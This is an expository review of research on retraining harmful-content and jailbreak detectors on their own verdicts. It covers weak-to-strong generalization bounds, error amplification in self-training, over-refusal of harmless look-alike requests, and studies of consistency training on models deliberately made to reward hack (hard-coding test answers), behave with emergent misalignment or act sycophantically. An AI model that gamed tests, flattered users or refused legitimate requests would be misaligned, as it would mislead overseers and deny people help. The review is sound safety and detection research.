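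In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) build the contrast into the training data and use ordinary cross-entropy loss. Their classifier reads a text and a question about it, such as whether the text promotes violence, and answers yes or no. They train it on the same text with a question whose answer is yes and with a question about a neighboring category whose answer is no, so it can't succeed by answering yes to anything that sounds dangerous. This addresses the "overflowing" that Martin and Roger found, where a model trained to flag one kind of harm began to flag others.

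Most of the 54.1 million training examples use annotations from public datasets, after a language model removed text examples whose labels differed from its own. Another 4.4 million are texts and questions that a language model generated with the labels fixed in advance. Calvi and colleagues tested the effect of these generated pairs on questions from a different set of categories. Recall rose from 46% to 95% and F1 from 61.1 to 84.4, but precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%.

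The F1 gain hides a large increase in false alarms, where the model answers yes to a question that the text doesn't match. The false-alarm rate, inferred from the published figures, rose from about 8% to about 50%, so a large part of the gain resembles what a lower threshold would give. Calvi and colleagues then blended the model's weights with those of two others, a version trained only on public data and a general-purpose model. The blended model had 86% recall and 92% precision, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 12%. Most of the real improvement in telling matches from non-matches appeared after this step.

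Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tried to target the misses more directly. They first trained a small text encoder with a contrastive loss, using the harmful and harmless labels released with four datasets. This raised accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 points for a detector that compares each message with typical harmful and harmless examples. They then grouped the harmful cases into clusters, identified those with many misses, and gave a separate classifier each message's distance to those clusters. This barely helped, with the share of harmful cases missed rising from 5.6% to 6.4% on one dataset and falling from 16.9% to 16.8% on another.

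The learned arrangement also transferred poorly. When Qiu and Li trained on one dataset and tested on another, a linear classifier missed 17% of harmful cases on average and flagged 47% of harmless ones. Changing the decision rule to the one based on typical examples mostly exchanged false alarms for misses, as that detector missed 26% and flagged 33%.

### Separating harmful requests from harmless look-alikes

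If a language model's refusals count as detections, its refusals of harmless requests are also false alarms. Chen, Hao and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmful requests and for harmless ones that models tend to refuse (*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, 2026). The two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, so the overlap doesn't prove that the deeper layers have lost the distinction.

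Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 harmless look-alikes, labeling each prompt by the dataset it came from. Their contrastive loss pushes the harmful prompts and the look-alikes apart at the final layer. Harmful examples all train the model to refuse in similar ways, and their combined effect can make it refuse look-alikes too. To counter this, the method also finds the ten main directions of the training updates from harmful examples and removes those directions from the updates for look-alikes.

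On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, the original model answered 26%. Ordinary fine-tuning on similar data raised this to 66%. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 69%, and adding both components raised it to 77%. The model's safety score on a separate set of harmful requests was 96% both before training and with the full method. As with UniGuard, most of the improvement came from suitable labeled examples, and the contrastive loss alone added little. On Gemma-7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share answered from 62% to 58%, while the full method raised it to 70%.

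Developers can also write the look-alikes themselves. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) creates a harmless counterpart for every subcategory of harm, keeping the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changing the intent or framing. If the rewriting removes the harmful intent, these counterparts make good negatives because their labels don't depend on a detector's output.

For the example pool, a modest amount of human labeling would supply everything the Correct-N-Contrast rule needs. Reviewers who read the 750 flagged messages and the second look's 478 candidates would find 600 hits, 280 misses, 150 false alarms and 198 harmless messages that the detector correctly passed. The developer could pair hits with misses, push the hits away from the 150 false alarms and push the misses away from the 198 harmless messages. Because the negatives would come only from these reviewed messages, training would not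 push the hits away from the 120 misses that the second look failed to find. Whether training would also bring those 120 closer to the hits depends on how much they have in common with the 280 that the second look found.

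## When training on detections reaches the misses

Training on the 280 misses that the second look recovered can help with the other 120 only if the retrained detector treats the two groups alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) states this as a measurable condition and proves a limit on how many mistakes can remain after training when the condition holds.

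In weak-to-strong generalization, a student model outperforms the weaker teacher whose labels it learned from. The proofs of this effect don't depend on how the teacher produced its labels, so they also cover a student detector trained on the verdicts of its earlier version.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

Lang and colleagues distinguish two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than its training labels on the labeled cases. In coverage expansion, it does well on cases that had no label. Which effect a detector needs depends on what the developer does with the unflagged messages.

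If the developer labels all the examples the detector didn't flag "harmless", the 400 misses enter training with wrong labels, and the retrained detector has to overcome those labels to catch them. If the developer leaves the unflagged examples out, the training data doesn't cover the misses, and the detector has to generalize to them from the hits. Using two thresholds gives a mixture. For example, 67 misses might fall below the lower threshold and be labeled "harmless", while the other 333 stay unlabeled.

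The theorems require that fewer than half of the pseudo-labels in each true class be wrong. When every unflagged message is labeled harmless, every harmful message the detector misses gets the wrong label, so recall must exceed 50%. The example detector's recall is 60% overall but only 10% on disguised messages, so it meets the requirement only if plain and disguised messages count as one class. With two thresholds, 67 of the 667 harmful messages that get a label (10%) are labeled incorrectly.

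### Neighborhoods, robustness and expansion

A message's neighborhood is the set of messages that a small change could turn it into, such as its fluent paraphrases. The developer chooses which changes count, but if one message is in another's neighborhood, the second must also be in the first's.

A detector is robust at a message if it gives the same verdict to the message and all its neighbors. Pinneri and Louizos's tests with paraphrases showed that few detectors come close to this. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their theorems for detectors that give most messages the same verdict as most of their neighbors. For example, if a random paraphrase changes the verdict 1% of the time, at most 5% of messages can get a different verdict from more than a fifth of their neighbors.

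Expansion describes how densely two groups of messages are connected. Group *B* expands into group *A* with factor *c* if, for every part *U* of *B* that makes up more than a share *q* of it,

P(N(*U*) | *A*) > *c* × P(*U* | *B*)

Here N(*U*) is the set of all neighbors of *U*, P(*U* | *B*) is the share of *B* that lies in *U*, and P(N(*U*) | *A*) is the share of *A* that has a neighbor in *U*. Suppose *B* is the unlabeled misses, *A* is the hits and *c* is 0.8. Then for any half of the misses, more than 40% of the hits must have a neighbor in that half. The condition doesn't apply to very small parts, and it only has to hold for sets of messages that some possible student would robustly get wrong, or robustly get right.

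Expansion matters because it penalizes copying the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a hit and a miss are neighbors, and the miss is wrongly labeled "harmless". A robust detector must give both the same verdict. Calling both harmless contradicts the hit's correct label, while flagging both contradicts only the miss's wrong label. When most labels are right and the connections are dense, a detector that treats neighbors alike fits its training labels better by correcting the mistakes than by copying them.

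### The bound for wrongly labeled misses

Theorem 4.1 in the paper covers pseudolabel correction. For the harmful class, it gives

*E* ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] × ρ + *D* + α × (1 − 3*c*/2)

- *E* is the retrained detector's true error, the share of labeled harmful messages that it misses.
- α is the share of those messages with a wrong pseudo-label.
- ρ is the share at which the retrained detector is not robust.
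- *D* is the share on which it disagrees with the pseudo-label.
- *c* is the expansion factor from the correctly labeled messages to the wrongly labeled ones.

The ignored share *q* must be below ¾(1 − 2α), and the messages where the detector disagrees with the label or is not robust must make up at most (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4 of the class.

If the example developer labels all unflagged messages harmless, α is 0.40. Suppose the retrained detector disagrees with 30% of the labels on harmful messages and is not robust at 2% of them. If *c* is 0.9, the bound is 0.24, so the missed share must fall from 40% to 24% or less. If *c* is 0.6, the bound is 0.42, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. Robustness also matters more when recall is this low, because the factor in front of ρ grows with α. The factor is 0.25 at α = 0.10 and 4 at α = 0.40, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

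The theorem does not cover a detector that copies every label, because that detector could not be robust. It would flag the hits and pass the misses, so every hit with a miss as a neighbor would have a neighbor with the opposite verdict. Under the expansion condition, all but a share *q* of the hits have such a neighbor, so the detector would fail the theorem's second condition. The formula would be wrong for this detector, which would have *D* = 0 and a true error of 40%, because with *c* = 0.9 the last two terms add up to a negative number.

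### The bound for unlabeled misses

Theorem 4.2 covers coverage expansion. The error on unlabeled harmful messages is at most

[1 + α / (1 − 2α)] × ρ + max(*q*, (*D* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α)))

α and *D* still refer to the labeled harmful messages, while ρ now refers to the unlabeled ones. The theorem needs two kinds of expansion. The unlabeled messages that the student gets wrong must expand into the correctly labeled ones, and those it gets right must expand into the wrongly labeled ones. It also requires *D* + ρ to be less than *c*(1 − *q* − α).

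Take the two-threshold example, with α = 0.10, and suppose that *D* is 0.15, ρ is 0.05 and *q* is 0.02.

| | *c* = 0.8 | *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for non-robust messages | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Term for robust mistakes | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the error | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Unlabeled misses that may remain, out of 333 | 55 | 185 |

The second bound is useless, because tossing a coin for each message would miss only half of them.

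The proof works by counting the student's disagreements with the labels. Let *u* be the share of the unlabeled harmful messages that the student robustly misses. With *c* = 0.8, at least 0.8*u* of the hits have a neighbor in this group, and the student has to call those hits harmless too. Since hits make up 90% of the labeled harmful messages, the student disagrees with the labels on at least 0.72*u* of those messages. The student robustly catches the remaining 0.95 − *u*. By the same reasoning, it also flags at least 0.8 × (0.95 − *u*) of the wrongly labeled messages, which adds at least 0.08 × (0.95 − *u*) to the disagreement. The total can't exceed the observed 0.15, so *u* is at most about 0.12. If the student also misses all of the 5% of messages where it is not robust, it misses at most about 0.17 of the unlabeled harmful messages.

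Blum and Mitchell's co-training theorem is a special case. Lang and colleagues treat two web pages as neighbors if they have the same text but different links. A classifier that uses only the text is then robust everywhere, and *c* is 1 if text and links are independent within each class.

A low bound for the harmful class is not enough, since a detector that flagged everything would miss nothing. The bounds apply separately to harmless messages, where they have to be extremely tight. Suppose a developer labels every message with the original detector's verdict, and the retrained detector disagrees with 990 of the labels on harmless messages, or 1%. The original detector made only 150 false alarms, so at most 150 of these disagreements can be corrections, and at least 840 are new false alarms.

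### The experiment with movie reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb movie reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The teacher was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse was true. Otherwise it gave no label, so it labeled only 6% of reviews. The student was a linear classifier that used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a vector.

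These are the results for the reviews that the rule did label, using the student's worst error in five training runs.

| True class | Rule's error | Measured expansion | Calculated bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes in the negative class, where expansion was high. In the positive class, where expansion was lower, the worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule. The average run was about 2 points more accurate than the rule, but that difference is well within the variation between runs. The bounds correctly separated the class that improved from the one that didn't, although two classes are very little evidence.

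On the 94% of reviews without a label, the student's worst error was 0.16 for negative reviews (the bound was 0.37) and 0.29 for positive ones (the bound was 0.33). Expansion was a poorer guide here to which class would do better, since the negative class had much lower expansion into correctly labeled reviews (0.16 compared with 0.75) but also the lower error.

In the same experiment, accuracy depended heavily on the student's representation. A student that used only word counts reproduced the rule exactly on the labeled reviews and called every other review negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The same kind of student reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, so word counts contained enough information for the task. But the student trained on the rule's labels could fit them perfectly using only the words "incredible" and "horrible", and nothing in its training pushed it to treat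 paraphrases alike. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% when trained on the rule's labels and 89.4% when trained on true ones.

### Testing expansion by paraphrasing

Checking expansion directly on a set of messages doesn't work, because even a large random sample will rarely contain two messages that paraphrase each other. Lang and colleagues instead generated the paraphrases. They had a language model paraphrase a mislabeled review without either of the rule's words, then had GPT-4 paraphrase the result with the word that would lead the rule to label it correctly. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden".

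A developer could adapt this to test whether training is likely to correct a detector's misses.

1. Collect messages that reviewers have confirmed as hits or misses, such as the 600 hits and the 280 misses from the second look.
2. Paraphrase each miss, keeping its intent, until the original detector flags it.
3. Train a student on the pseudo-labels. Calculate the share of all the misses that have a flagged paraphrase which the student robustly catches, and divide it by the share of the original hits that the student robustly catches.
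4. Repeat with students trained on different random parts of the data and keep the lowest result. Lang and colleagues used five students, each trained on 80% of the labeled cases.

Suppose paraphrasing turns 210 of the 280 misses into hits, and the student robustly catches 190 of those 210 paraphrases and 570 of the 600 original hits. The estimate of *c* is then (190/280) / (570/600), or 0.71. If the student keeps nearly all the original hits, the estimate is close to the share of misses that paraphrasing can connect to hits.

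For unlabeled misses, the main test starts from the hits instead. The developer paraphrases them until they fall among the unlabeled cases, then checks how many of these paraphrases the student gets wrong. The bound also requires a similar test that starts from the wrongly labeled misses.

Both tests have serious limits. The lowest result from five students is only a rough guide to the worst case, because finding the true minimum is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues also omitted the non-robust terms when calculating their bounds, so the figures for the movie reviews are not strict guarantees.

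The choice of misses can also bias the result. A random audit would find too few misses for a useful estimate. The second look found 280, but a more careful reading can catch these, so they are probably better connected to the hits than the remaining 120 are. If so, an estimate from the 280 would be too high for the rest.

The paraphrases must also keep the true label. Adding an openly violent sentence to almost any message would make the detector flag it, but the flag wouldn't show whether the original message should have been flagged. Lang and colleagues checked labels with a classifier trained on true labels, which a developer trying to avoid human labeling wouldn't have.

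Allowing larger changes makes expansion easier to achieve but robustness harder, and it also brings in more neighbors from the other class. An earlier theorem shows how costly this can be for a rare class. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, analyze training that fits pseudo-labels while penalizing different verdicts on neighbors. The best detector under this objective satisfies

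error ≤ [2 / (*c* − 1)] × (pseudo-label error) + [2*c* / (*c* − 1)] × μ

μ is a limit on the share of cases that a small change could move into the other class. The *c* here is a different quantity. It compares the size of a group's neighborhood with the size of the group itself, and it has to exceed 3. The theorem also requires fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class to be wrong, which rules out the example detector.

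A better detector, with 80% recall and the same 150 false alarms, would make 350 errors in the pool, or 0.35%. With *c* = 5, the first term of the bound is half that, or 0.175%. But if μ is 0.2%, or one message in 500, the second term is 0.5%. The total is then about 0.68%, nearly twice the error before training. Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes often differ by only a few words, so it is hard to keep μ small with paraphrases.

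### Linked and isolated misses

A detector might miss two messages that both ask for help stealing passwords. The first presents the request as dialogue for a film, and the detector flags it once a paraphrase drops a sentence of the framing. This is a linked miss, because small changes can turn it into a hit. The second is in a cipher, and it is an isolated miss because the detector still misses it after it is reworded and encoded again.

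Whether a miss is isolated depends on the detector as well as the message. Decoding the cipher would turn the second message into a hit, but that link is useful only if the student classifies the coded and decoded versions the same way. A large language model that can read the cipher might, but a small classifier would treat them as unrelated strings.

Isolated misses also make averages misleading. Suppose 83 of the 333 unlabeled misses are in the cipher and the other 250 are linked to hits. The set of all coded messages has no neighbors among the hits, so expansion fails for the class as a whole. Lang and colleagues' theorems also hold for smaller groups within a class, so the developer can apply them to the linked messages alone. With the earlier values and *c* = 0.8, the detector would still miss at most about 41 of the 250 linked messages after training, but this bound would not cover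 the 83 coded ones. Recall could rise substantially while the detector still missed every coded message. The average gains from Martin and Roger's repeated self-labeling don't rule this out.

In the model that Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) present in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, the useful link is a set of cases that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can learn. Other cases contain just one of the two. The teacher uses the easy pattern to label the cases with both correctly. The student can then learn the hard pattern from those cases and apply it where it appears alone. Yarowsky's classifier learned the cue "animal" this way, from sentences that also contained the seed word "life".

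For a detector, the cases with both patterns would be messages that combine a disguise with some blunt wording. The example detector's 40 disguised hits are probably of this kind. Only these 40 of the 750 flagged messages provide data for learning to recognize disguises. In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, a student with very few such cases struggled with the hard pattern and could get worse at the easy one. As the number of such cases grew, the student improved sharply and eventually came close to one trained on true labels.

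Shin and colleagues also propose a way to find these cases without labels. They treat the teacher's low-confidence cases as having only the hard pattern, then look for confident cases with similar features. This could fail for classifiers that are confident about many of their misses, as Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard were.

Choosing anchors strictly can also remove the links. Appendix C of *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) applies Lang and colleagues' bounds to filtering by confidence. Raising the threshold lowers the share of wrong labels, but it also shrinks the labeled set and makes it less like the unlabeled one. In the example, a higher threshold would probably remove many of the 40 disguised hits first.

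### Adding the missing links

Developers can sometimes create links themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training...*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to outline overlapping cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. Their teacher, a general-purpose image model called SAM, outlines separate nuclei well but not overlapping ones. The researchers copied nuclei that SAM had outlined cleanly and pasted them over others, which gave them overlapping examples with known outlines and no human labeling.

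Consistency training works similarly. A developer who knows about the cipher can use it to encode requests that the detector already catches. This produces labeled examples of the kind of coded request that the detector misses.

Self-training can also reach distant cases through a series of small steps. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) studies a classifier that retrains on its own labels each time its data changes. If the classes stay well separated and equally common, and each change is small, the error after *T* steps is at most exp(*kT*) times the starting error, where *k* is a constant. Adapting directly to the final data has no such guarantee, and accuracy can be 0% after two steps' worth of change. For a detector, this suggests training on lightly disguised messages before heavily disguised ones.

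The protection is limited because errors can still compound from step to step. The paper constructs a case in which a starting error of 1% grows to at least 16% after ten steps. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a much tighter bound for the same procedure, with a sampling error that shrinks as the total number of cases across all steps grows. Both results concern an ordered series of datasets, whereas ordinary traffic mixes messages with all degrees of disguise. A developer would first have to sort the messages by how heavily they are disguised, and the detector's own scores are probably a poor guide to that for the messages it misses.

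### When the student copies the mistakes anyway

Lang and colleagues' bounds apply to a student that stays robust, but they don't guarantee that training will produce one. A large network can eventually memorize wrong labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that a small neural network trained on labels from a linear network can correct those labels early in training when data is abundant. They also observe that training for too long can undo some of the gain.

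Adding more pseudo-labels can cause a similar problem. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student and a teacher that are the same kind of linear model. The student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of pseudo-labels, because it learns too little from fewer and reproduces the teacher's noise with more. Linear models are far simpler than language models, so this result shows that the problem can occur, but not how many pseudo-labels it would take in a language model.

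A student that has corrected its teacher must disagree with it somewhere. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) characterizes the student's gain in terms of this disagreement. However, measuring the disagreement on unlabeled messages may not be enough for a developer to determine how much the student has improved.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that, without further assumptions, unlabeled data can't be used to tell whether training reduced the error. They construct two possible truths that fit the same unlabeled data, teacher and student. By my calculation from their formulas, training lowers the average squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 under one truth and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 under the other, even though the student and teacher disagree by the same amount in both cases.

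In detection, the equivalent case is a retrained detector that flags 300 messages the old one passed. Those messages could be recovered misses or new false alarms, and comparing the two detectors' verdicts can't distinguish them. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels is enough to tell. Paraphrasing can indicate in advance whether training could teach the detector to catch the misses, but a developer still needs human labels to find out whether it did.

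## When training on detections deepens existing errors

Lang and colleagues' bounds are most useful when wrong labels are a minority of each class and have many correctly labeled neighbors. A detector's mistakes are rarely spread that evenly. The example detector mislabels 7% of plain harmful messages as harmless, but 90% of disguised ones. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match a teacher with systematic errors inherits those errors even when data is abundant. More unlabeled messages would therefore not fix the problem, and training can make the detector worse at some kinds of message.

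### Why strong groups gain more

In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) measured how much different groups of cases benefit from pseudo-labels. They compared the accuracy of image and text classifiers on each group before and after self-training. A group could be a whole class, such as photographs of dogs, or part of one.

The classifiers in the study learn to give altered copies of a case the same label as the original. When a classifier already handles a group well, that label is usually right, and training on the copies helps it recognize more cases of the same kind. When it handles a group poorly, the label is often wrong, and it learns to give the copies the same wrong label.

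Zhu and colleagues turn this into a pair of bounds. Suppose a group has *n* human-labeled cases and *N* cases in total, every case has one true class, and the pseudo-labels are hard. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error with human labels only ≤ √(2 log(4/δ) / *n*)

error with pseudo-labels added ≤ *e* + √(2 log(4/δ) / *N*)

where *e* is the share of the *N* labels that are wrong. With 100 human labels, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the square root falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Pseudo-labels therefore improve the bound only if fewer than about 27% of the labels are wrong. At 10% wrong, the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.13, and at 40% wrong it rises to 0.43. These are upper limits on the error, so they suggest which groups are at risk without proving that any group will lose. They also assume that the classifier labels the pool only once. Zhu and colleagues call this a worst case, because most methods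 update the labels throughout training.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 used MixMatch, which averages a model's predictions over several altered copies of an image, makes the average more confident, and trains the model on the result. With 25 human labels for each of the ten classes, accuracy on automobiles started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs rose somewhat but stayed low. When five of the classes had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs ended lower than it started. When half of the classes had 20 labels each and the rest had 10 each, two classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four under a similar method called UDA.

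### The benefit ratio

To compare groups that start at different levels, Zhu and colleagues define

benefit ratio = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (attainable accuracy − accuracy before)

The attainable accuracy is what the same classifier reaches when all the training data has true labels. A ratio of 1 means pseudo-labels worked as well as true ones, and a negative ratio means the group lost accuracy.

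Suppose training on detections raises one group's accuracy from 90% to 94% when 95% is attainable, and lowers another's from 55% to 52% when 85% is attainable. The ratios of actual to attainable gain are 4/5 = 0.8 and −3/30 = −0.1. If the groups are the same size, average accuracy rises from 72.5% to 73%, which hides the second group's loss.

The ratio can mislead if it is read alone. If the weak group had instead gone from 55% to 70%, its ratio would be 0.5, still below the strong group's 0.8, even though it would have gained 15 points and the strong group only 4. The ratio is also much noisier for strong groups, because a one-point change in accuracy moves it by 0.2 in the strong group and by only 0.03 in the weak group. A developer who uses pseudo-labels to avoid human labeling also won't know the attainable accuracy, which is needed to calculate the ratio. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating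 it from other knowledge about the task.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a better measure of a detector than accuracy, but it can rise even as the detector gets worse on the hardest messages. Suppose retraining raises the example detector's plain hits from 560 to 580 and lowers its disguised hits from 40 to 36. Overall recall would rise from 60% to 61.6%, even though the detector would catch fewer of the disguised messages, which it already missed most often.

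### Uneven gains in text classifiers

Zhu and colleagues found the same tendency in text. On Yahoo! Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics, topics with higher starting accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios, even though every topic had the same number of examples.

They also used Jigsaw Toxicity, a set of online comments labeled toxic or not, and grouped the comments by the race they mention. These are the benefit ratios when the classifier started with 400 human labels drawn at random.

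| Race mentioned | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Black | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Latino | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| White | −0.10 | 0.29 |

Accuracy on toxic comments is recall, and lower accuracy on non-toxic comments means more false alarms. For comments that mention Black or Latino people, the classifier caught more toxic ones but also flagged more harmless ones. It did the reverse for comments that mention white people. Moving the threshold separately for each group would have similar effects, so some of the gains may not reflect a better ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The individual figures are also noisy, since the smallest test groups probably contained only a few dozen comments.

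Training on a language model's labels can cause a related problem. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, had Qwen2.5 models label texts and then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on those labels. One task was to separate hate speech from merely offensive language in tweets, where the classes are very uneven in size. RoBERTa reached 83.9% accuracy when trained on labels from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 91.1% when trained on human labels. The gap was larger in macro-F1, which weights all classes equally: 56.5 with Qwen labels and 75.2 with human labels. On movie reviews, half of them positive, the two kinds of label gave results within a point of each other.

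Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that the labeler and the classifier trained on its labels both did worst on the rare classes. A bigger labeler didn't solve this, as its labels gave a lower macro-F1 on the tweets than those of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (65.2). Adding machine-labeled texts also stopped helping sooner than adding human-labeled ones.

This experiment shows that a classifier inherits the weak classes of its labeler. It doesn't show a weak class getting worse, because it compares the classifier with human labels instead of with an earlier version of the classifier, and the labeler was a different model. The closest evidence on worsening comes from *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), which found that students ended up more biased than their teachers. It suggests that a student may amplify whatever bias is left in a partly corrected teacher.

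Weak classes don't always get worse, though. *Classifier-Dependent Benefits of Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Android Malware Attribution* (2026) sorted apps into five classes, with human labels for 5% of the apps. Pseudo-labels raised F1 from 12.5% to 26.3% on adware, the hardest class, but by only 0.8 points on harmless apps, which started at 62.8%. This combination of classifier and label budget gained the most overall, so it is a favorable case. Adware may have improved because the classifier's few confident adware labels were mostly right. If so, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels used in training would be a better warning sign than a class's starting F1.

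### Misbehavior that stays the same across prompts

Consistency training has a similar problem. If a model behaves badly on both the plain and the altered version of a prompt, it has only bad behavior to learn from.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests this on 108 models that the researchers trained to misbehave. They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and introduced four kinds of fault.

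- Reward hacking is gaming the way a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers that a program's tests expect.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on something narrow, in this case risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation here means judging a restaurant review to be positive because it mentions "ambiance".
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

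The sycophantic models learned this behavior from only about 20 examples, all of which showed the model confirming a user's correct answer. They then confirmed wrong answers 78% of the time on average.

The researchers applied seven consistency methods to these models, in 602 runs. Two of the methods were BCT, which matches outputs across plain and altered prompts, and ACT, which matches activations. In the other five, the model generates new training answers and a procedure scores, compares or revises them. One of these keeps the answer the model gives the highest probability, and another prompts the model to improve its own draft. As a control, the researchers trained models on their single most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring or revision.

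The table shows the average change in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage points.

| Fault | Average rate before | ACT | BCT | Self-training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

ACT and BCT almost always reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment. ACT clearly increased sycophancy, which fell in only 2 of its 20 runs. It is unclear whether BCT also increased it, because sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs, which could easily happen by chance if BCT had no consistent effect (p = 0.26). The other five methods changed sycophancy by between −1.7 and +7.8 points on average. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs.

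The large reductions may partly be due to damage to the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, models averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. A model that has lost much of its ability will probably be worse at gaming a test. Damage could also explain some of the extra sycophancy, because agreeing with a user is easier than working out the right answer.

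The researchers' explanation is that reward hacking is brittle and sycophancy is stable. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely. When an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. A good answer has a chance to win only if some versions of the answer lack the fault.

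Whether a fault is brittle can depend on the model. In ten exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the five methods that generate new answers raised reward hacking by 23 points on average and never reduced it. The researchers suggest that larger models may carry out the same exploits more coherently.

Training on majority votes gives an extreme example of a stable error taking over. In this method, a model answers each math problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained this way came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its training reward rose while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. The example detector's equivalent would be calling every message harmless.

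A wrong majority doesn't always have this effect. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that label-free methods of this kind recover most of the gain from training on correct answers. In one experiment, the starting model's majority answer was right on only 33% of problems, and the majority answer during training was only slightly more accurate. The danger is probably greatest when the same wrong answer is common across many problems, as "1" was.

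### Whether selection is to blame

Several of the methods generate a few candidate answers and train on the one with the highest score. The researchers prove that the effect of this selection on misbehavior depends on η(*s*), the chance that an answer with score *s* is bad. If η rises with the score, picking the highest-scoring of several independent answers raises the rate of bad answers, and adding more candidates never lowers it. If η falls with the score, selection reduces the rate.

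Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are bad but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single random answer is bad 50% of the time. With two candidates, at least one scores high 75% of the time, so the selected answer is bad with probability

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55

With four candidates the rate would be about 59%, and it could never exceed 60%.

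A developer who samples several verdicts on a message and keeps the most confident one faces the same risk, because detectors like Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard can be confident even when they miss something.

In the experiments, however, selection doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Across ten bands of candidates sorted by score, the rate of bad answers usually varied by less than ten percentage points, and in one typical case it ranged from 47% to 56%. Even if the rate rose steadily by ten points from the lowest band to the highest, picking the highest-scoring of three candidates would raise it by less than 3 points. That is far too little to explain the largest effect among these methods, a 27.7-point fall in reward hacking.

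Removing selection also made little difference. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the method in which the model scores its own answers reduced reward hacking by 22% with one candidate, which leaves nothing to select from, and not at all with eight. The researchers conclude that the effect came mainly from the new training answers as a whole. These answers differ in content and style from what the model would normally write, so they can change its behavior even without selection. The researchers add that they do not yet have a full causal explanation.

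Sycophancy may be a partial exception. The self-training control left it almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while the five methods that score, compare or revise answers raised it by about 4 points on average. This suggests that those extra steps add to sycophancy, but the evidence is weak because only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison, and most of the five also sampled their answers at random, unlike the control.

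Using a separately trained reward model, which scores answers for quality, to pick the training answers didn't avoid the problem. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was small, at 1.5 points.

### Why filtered pairs give better results

The models that Irpan and colleagues improved with BCT and ACT mostly behaved well on plain prompts, and the researchers kept only jailbreak pairs in which the model had refused the plain request. The deliberately sycophantic models were often sycophantic on plain prompts too, so their training targets contained sycophancy.

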